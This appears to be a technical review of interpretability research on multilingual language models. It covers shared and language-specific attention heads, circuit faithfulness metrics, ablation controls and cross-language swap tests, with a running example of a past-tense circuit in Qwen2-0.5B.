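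Spelling is only part of the explanation. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for features with high average activation in one of ten languages and low activation in the rest. When they put a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature became more active on the noun and the feature for the noun's own language became less active. The noun was the same, so the features must also respond to the language of the surrounding text.

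Removing two such features made the model much worse at predicting text in their language but had little effect on other languages. French and Spanish again overlapped. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

These studies are compatible with the evidence for shared agreement heads. Their methods select components that are active in few languages, so they would exclude a component that handled agreement in 24 languages. The studies also cover feed-forward neurons and features, whereas Gidi and colleagues tested only attention heads.

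### Separate heads for language and meaning

Translation can be used to look for both kinds of information in attention heads. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave models five example translations followed by a new sentence. They corrupted these prompts in two ways. In one, the example translations were correct but in a mixture of languages, so they did not show which language to write in. In the other, the examples were in the right language but unrelated to the source sentences, so they did not show that the meaning should be preserved. The researchers then identified "language heads" and "translation heads" by patching activations from the clean prompts into the corrupted ones.

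The researchers tested translation between English and ten other languages, in both directions. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for the two jobs had an overlap of 0.13, so about 23% of the heads on each list were also on the other. When they added the average outputs of the top 1% of heads of each kind to the residual stream, the model translated about as well without instructions as it normally did with them. Adding outputs from only one kind did not work well.

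The effect of removing 1% of the heads, this time with instructions in the prompts, depended on the target language. Without its language heads, the model mixed several languages in one sentence when translating from English, instead of keeping to the target language. When translating into English, it still wrote English. The researchers suspect that English is the model's default because it dominates the training data.

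The same few language heads mattered for nearly all the languages, but their output changed with the target language. It promoted words such as "French" and "Québec" for one target language and "Kenya" and "Tanzania" for Swahili. A model can handle languages differently with the same heads, and a heatmap of which heads matter would not show this difference. The translation heads' output, by contrast, worked almost as well when the researchers took it from another pair of languages, except in cases involving Wolof, which the model is weak in.

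*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, along with language-specific features that helped it answer in the right language.

### Does sharing follow the operation or the language?

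Gidi and colleagues argue that whether a model uses the same heads across languages depends less on which language it is processing than on whether the sentence requires the same grammatical operation. English is their best evidence. The number direction in Gemma also supports their view, since it changes the verb in two languages. If their view holds for tense, the Spanish test proposed earlier should show Qwen using its past-tense heads.

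The language also affects which neurons are used. Among languages that mark the same category, related ones have more neurons in common, which the operation alone would not predict. This may be partly because a category such as "tense" covers different operations in different languages. English has a simple choice between "visit" and "visited", while Spanish also distinguishes "visité" ("I visited") from "visitaba" ("I was visiting" or "I used to visit"). Stańczak and colleagues found that categories with more possible values generally had less overlap, which fits this explanation, although number and person were exceptions.

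Swedish could help separate the two influences. It has no agreement but marks the past, so "talar" ("speak") becomes "talade" ("spoke"). If the operation determines which heads are used, Swedish should use similar heads to Spanish when the prompts contrast past with present, even if it doesn't when they contrast "I" with "he". Because Swedish has distinct past and present forms, researchers could use minimal-pair recovery and avoid the weak signal that makes its agreement results hard to interpret.

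## Testing whether a proposed circuit explains the behaviour

Removing the copy heads or the late feed-forward layers makes Qwen's English answers worse, so these parts help produce "visited". This does not show that they are enough on their own, or that researchers have found every part that matters. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for such questions when they described the circuit for names in GPT-2 small.

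### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The tests compare the whole model, *M*, with the proposed circuit, *C*. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other attention head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They then measured *F*, the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name. Each test uses its own formula:

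faithfulness gap = |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

incompleteness for a set of heads *K* = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

minimality score of head *v* = |*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model. It is complete if the circuit and the model still perform about equally well after any set *K* of the circuit's heads is removed from both. It is minimal if it has no unnecessary heads. This means that for each head *v*, there is some set *K* of the circuit's other heads such that, once *K* is removed, removing *v* as well changes the circuit's performance substantially.

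Suppose two heads, A and B, can each signal the past. The logit difference between "visited" and "visit" is 4 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. A third head, N, has no effect.

| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest incompleteness | Minimality score of the least useful head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A, B, N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. The first is incomplete because removing A leaves it with nothing, while the model still has B. The third contains a head it doesn't need. The minimality test allows other heads to be missing because, in the second circuit, removing A alone has no effect, but removing it after B lowers the score from 4 to 0.

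The circuit for names had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, compared with a logit difference of 3.56 for the whole model, so it reproduced 87% of the model's performance. Completeness was harder to test because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model performed similarly. But when they chose heads one at a time to widen the gap between the two, they found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed several types of head, and the researchers could not explain them. Every head passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

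A simpler circuit, without the negative and backup heads, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1. This was smaller than the full circuit's gap, but random removals easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. An incomplete circuit can still match the model closely if its omissions offset one another, for instance when it lacks both heads that raise the right answer's score and heads that lower it.

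All these tests left the feed-forward layers in place. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the task when they removed any one of these layers except the first, but failed when they removed all the later ones. The 87% therefore measures how well the chosen heads work with every feed-forward layer intact. The proposed explanation for the past tense includes late feed-forward layers, so researchers would have to test those layers too.

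### Removing a circuit and running it alone

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish four experiments that researchers use to evaluate circuits:

| Prompt | Change | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Disrupt the circuit | The model loses the answer |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The model recovers the answer |
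| Clean | Disrupt everything else | The model keeps the answer |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The model still lacks the answer |

Zhang and colleagues ran the first kind of experiment on the past-tense circuit, and Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test is an example of the third. The second kind, like the third, measures whether a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but less strictly, because signals from the restored heads can pass through components outside the circuit.

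The copy heads, past-tense heads and late feed-forward layers would almost certainly fail a faithfulness test by themselves, because the copy heads depend on earlier components to find the verb. Zhang and colleagues did not trace those components. A fair test would first have to identify them, perhaps by patching between prompts with different verbs, and add them to the circuit.

Researchers could also run such a test in Chinese by scoring the logit of 参观 ("visit") against that of another verb, instead of comparing two forms of the same verb. They could then remove the past-tense heads and late feed-forward layers from the proposed circuit and run it on Chinese prompts. If Zhang and colleagues are right, this smaller circuit should still predict the correct Chinese verb. On English prompts, it should predict the right verb but not whether the form is "visited" or "visit".

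### Controls for misleading ablations

Setting a head's output to zero can disturb later layers, a problem that mean or resample ablation reduces. Mean ablation needs only a set of prompts, so researchers could use it in Chinese even though there is no minimal pair. For example, replacing the copy heads' outputs with their average over many verbs would remove the verb's identity but keep whatever those heads write on every such prompt.

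The choice of replacement also determines what the experiment tests. In the task with names, zeroing a head's output removes any signal that the next word should be a name, while replacing it with its average over other sentences with names preserves that signal. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation for studies that include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for studies concerned only with which name it outputs.

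Miller and colleagues demonstrated the difference between resampling and zero ablation on a tiny transformer whose program they knew exactly. It calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only the positions of the characters. Resampling replaces that connection's value with its value from another input, which changes nothing because positions are the same in every input. Zero ablation sets the value to zero, which destroys the information. Earlier researchers had tested three automated methods that used resampling, or an approximation of it, but had compared the results with the circuit needed under zero ablation, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit needed under resampling, and had all three methods score connections, each method recovered it perfectly.

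A second problem is self-repair, in which other components make up for a missing one. Wang and colleagues disabled GPT-2 small's three main name movers, which had little effect on the answer. They then repeated path patching and found eight backup heads that now influenced the logits more. Four closely resembled the name movers. The other four behaved differently before the ablation, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The researchers suggest that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this.

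Joint ablation is the control for self-repair. Removing heads 19.4 and 19.5 from Qwen barely changes the score of the correct past form. Researchers could remove these two past-tense heads, run path patching again and then also remove any heads whose influence had grown. If the score then fell sharply, the past-tense heads would matter more than they appear to, and other heads would be compensating for their removal. If it still barely changed, the model would probably get its past-tense signal elsewhere.

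An ablation may do harm simply because it removes part of a trained network. To check for this, researchers need to ablate other components of the same kind, in equal number and at a similar depth, and compare the results. Qwen2-0.5B has 14 heads per layer, so layer 19 contains 66 pairs that include neither past-tense head, and researchers could remove each pair in turn. Layer 21 contains 165 sets of three heads that include none of its three copy heads. If many of these sets lowered the verbs by 150 or 200 places when removed, researchers could infer little about copying from the fall after removing the copy heads.

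A control for removing Qwen's layers 20–23 should remove layers at a similar depth, because layers differ in importance. The first feed-forward layer is essential to GPT-2 small's performance on names, so removing a block that includes Qwen's first layer would be a poor control. Removing layers 16–19 would be a better one. Researchers would need to run the control in both languages, since the claim is that the late layers matter in English but not in Chinese.

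### How far the test affects the score

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then repeated the faithfulness test for the circuit for names, changing one choice at a time:

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Use outputs from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
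| Ablate at every token position, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Test only prompts where the right name comes second | Higher than where it comes first |

When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at specific positions, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the model did. They consider this troubling because this way of ablating best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit.

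Even the order of the arithmetic matters. In this invented example, the circuit does fairly well on one prompt and exaggerates a tiny preference on the other:

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000% |

Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.05 for the model, a score of 98%, whereas averaging the percentages gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found that some real prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent and that the rest varied widely. A circuit can match a model on average while matching it poorly on many individual sentences, so they recommend reporting the worst cases too.

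### Why overlap is a weak measure

Studies of multilingual models often compare lists of important components, but two circuits can share many components without being interchangeable. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) tested this in GPT-2 small by running each task's circuit on other tasks, with clean activations inside the circuit and all connections outside it corrupted. To compare tasks, it scored each circuit with the same formula as recovery in patching, where 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the whole model.

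One of their tasks was to name the country for a capital city. Another was to name a category, as in "diamonds, and other ___", where "gems" is correct. The circuits for these two tasks had an overlap of 0.58 (components in both divided by components in either). The circuit for categories reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the circuit for capitals reached only 0.2 on categories. A single overlap figure cannot show this difference. The circuit for categories was much larger, which probably helped it work on other tasks.

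Overlap in components still had a correlation of 0.86 with faithfulness across tasks. Circuits with almost no components in common rarely worked on each other's tasks. But moderate overlap was a poor guide to whether circuits would transfer, and most of the similarities between languages in this field seem to fall in that range.

Some connections also matter far more than others. One automated method, applied to verb agreement in sentences such as "The keys on the cabinet ___", found circuits that were completely unfaithful until they contained about 1,000 connections. It had underestimated the importance of an essential connection from the input to the first feed-forward layer.

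The same approach would give a stronger test of sharing between languages. Researchers could take BLOOM's circuit for English names, run it on Chinese prompts with the rest of the model disrupted, and then do the reverse. High scores in both directions would show that either circuit is enough for both languages, which a correlation of 0.72 between activation frequencies does not show. Gidi and colleagues could test agreement the same way. They compared where the important heads were in each language and what those heads attended to, but they patched only within each language.

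### Standard benchmarks for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which fixes many of these choices. It has four tasks, including the one with names, and gives each example a fixed counterfactual prompt, from which researchers take the replacement values. Some examples are private, and those for the names task contain words that the public examples do not. The models include Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a close relative of the model in the tense study.

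The benchmark scores a method for finding circuits instead of a single circuit. The method must produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Researchers plot faithfulness against size and calculate two areas:

- The area under the curve, called CPR, rewards methods that find components which help the model give the right answer.
- The area between the curve and a perfect score of 1, called CMD, penalises circuits that do better than the model as well as those that do worse. It suits researchers who also want to find the components that work against the answer.

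This avoids choosing a circuit size arbitrarily, but it includes very large circuits. Half of the size range covers circuits with more than half of the model's connections, while Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1–2% of them.

Mueller and colleagues also say that a model should generally do a task well before researchers analyse how it does so. Qwen2-0.5B meets this condition for English tense when researchers compare only two verb forms, but not for the Chinese prompts.

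Other work soon built on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still used CMD to compare methods on Llama 3.1.

Scoring a circuit with a common metric doesn't show that it holds for other wordings. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections on several versions of the task with names. With one automated method, a circuit found on prompts where the right name came first scored −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 when the order was reversed. The circuit for passive sentences scored −0.52 on its own prompts. Both circuits explained their own prompts poorly, so the results reflect the method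 as well as the change of wording. Zhang and colleagues used only one wording for tense, so the heads they found could depend on that wording.

### Transferring a signal between languages

If two languages use the same signal, a head's output from one language should have the right effect in the other. Researchers can test this by recording the output during a Chinese prompt, inserting it into a run on an English prompt and checking whether the expected English word becomes more likely.

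Some published experiments come close to this. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used a direction for grammatical number, found in English, to change Spanish verbs in Gemma 2B. Lasnier and colleagues reused the output of translation heads across language pairs. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with fifteen languages and four models. It covers verb agreement, the choice between "he" and "she", and a construction in which a question word stands for a missing object, as in "I know what she saw".

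They used distributed alignment search, which the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark had found to be the best method for locating a specific variable inside a model. It learns a direction **a** in the residual stream that controls the answer. Given the vector **b** from one sentence and **s** from its minimal pair, it changes only the component along **a**:

new vector = **b** + (**s** · **a** − **b** · **a**) **a**

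If **b** is (2, 1), **s** is (5, −3) and **a** is (0, 1), the new vector is (2, −3). The second entry now comes from the other sentence, and the first is unchanged.

The researchers learned a direction in one language and used it in another. For example, they could learn the direction for number from English sentences about "the man" and "the men", then use it to move the plural value from an Italian sentence into its singular counterpart. If the English direction also controls number in Italian, the model should switch from "è" ("is") to "sono" ("are").

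Directions transferred between languages significantly better than in the controls, for all three constructions and in all four models. One control paired the same subjects with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run", to check that the directions did not change predictions in general. Another applied each direction to a different construction. Transfer also worked with new grammatical words in the tests that allowed them, which makes it less likely that the directions encoded only particular translations.

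Languages with more similar syntax showed more transfer, but belonging to the same family did not reliably predict it. Smaller models did not share more than larger ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations. For agreement, the link between similar syntax and transfer was slightly stronger in larger models at some positions.

This method applies a direction from one language to another, but the value along that direction still comes from the second language. For example, the Italian plural value comes from an Italian sentence. The method therefore shows that both languages encode the contrast along a common direction, and a full swap would also test whether they use the same values. The directions are in the residual stream, so the results do not identify attention heads used for both languages. None of the three constructions involves tense, and Chinese could not be included in the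 number test because it lacks grammatical number.

### Similar geometry with different meanings

Even when two languages arrange their vectors in the same pattern, a swap can fail. In this invented example, the Chinese vectors are the English ones after a quarter turn:

| Meaning | English vector | Chinese vector |
|---|---|---|
| visit | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| walk | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The vectors for "visit" and "walk" are the same distance apart in Chinese as in English, so a measure that ignores rotation would rate the patterns as identical. But if researchers moved the Chinese vector for "visit" into an English run, later layers would treat it as "walk".

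*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) found a similar mismatch in small models trained to add numbers in two artificial languages. The models used closely overlapping parts of the residual stream for answers in both languages, but different directions for the same number. Adding a task in which order matters, such as subtraction, brought matching answers closer together. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) similarly concludes from a simplified model of language learning that more text in each language makes the patterns similar, but the languages use compatible coordinates only when some of the training text mixes them.

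In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) looked for this problem in five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The models solved the same school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers trained two sparse autoencoders at each chosen layer. Both learned to reconstruct the model's vectors, and one also learned to give similar features to text about the same mathematics problem in different languages.

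They then swapped values between languages:

1. Find the features that are active on the same problem in both languages.
2. Replace their values in one language with those from the other, leaving the remaining features unchanged.
3. Convert the features back into a vector, restore the part the autoencoder had failed to capture and let the model continue.
4. Measure how far the probabilities of the next token change, divided by the number of swapped features.

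A small change suggests that the values are interchangeable. The second autoencoder produced more similar geometry at nearly every layer, but this did not always make swaps less disruptive:

| Model | Layers where the second autoencoder reduced disruption |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0 of 16 |

Llama had the largest gain in geometric similarity at any single layer, but it benefited at fewer than half of its layers. Despite the zero for Gemma, 87–96% of its active features were already common to two languages with the first autoencoder, and making them more similar increased the disruption per feature.

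A feature with no influence on the answer would also pass this test, because swapping its value between languages would change nothing. Bogdanov and Huang therefore also tried values from a different problem and random values. Swapping values between languages on the same problem was less disruptive than using values from a different problem in 86% of comparisons, and less disruptive than using random values in 93%, so the values usually carried relevant information. The study covers only mathematics problems that a model solved in all six languages, so it doesn't show how often grammatical features fail to transfer.

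*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same caution to translation. In both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, 22 features recurred across four combinations of prompt, source and target language involving English, Chinese and Japanese. The study uses interventions to test whether a feature that starts a translation still has a causal effect when those languages change.

Similar controls would make the swap proposed earlier for Qwen's copy heads easier to interpret. In that swap, researchers would move the heads' outputs from a Chinese prompt with 参观 ("visit") into an English prompt with "walk" and check whether "visited" became more likely. Outputs from a Chinese prompt with the verb for "walk" should do little harm to the prediction of "walked", and outputs from three other heads in layer 21 should not favour "visited". Using outputs from an English prompt with "visit" would show how well the swap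 works within one language. If that swap failed, a failure with Chinese outputs would not show that the languages use different signals.

### Tests of the past-tense circuit

The table lists which of these tests Zhang and colleagues reported for Qwen's past-tense circuit. Their path patching replaces outputs with those from a real contrasting prompt, so the English evidence for the past-tense heads does not come from zero ablation alone.

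| Test | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching | English only | Heads 19.4 and 19.5 influence the logits most |
| Vocabulary projection | Yes | 19.4 and 19.5 promote past forms; 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 promote the verb and related words |
| Zero ablation of past-tense heads | Yes | English present forms rise about 83 places; correct past forms barely move |
| Zero ablation of copy heads | Yes | Verbs fall by about 142 to 221 places across the two languages |
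| Zero ablation of late feed-forward layers | Yes | English accuracy falls from 97% to 47%; Chinese zero-rank rate falls from 25% to 24% |
| Mean ablation | No | – |
| Faithfulness of the whole circuit | No | – |
| Completeness | No | – |
| Minimality | No | – |
| Joint ablation with backup heads | No | – |
| Random heads or layers of equal number and depth | No | – |
| Swap of outputs between English and Chinese | No | – |
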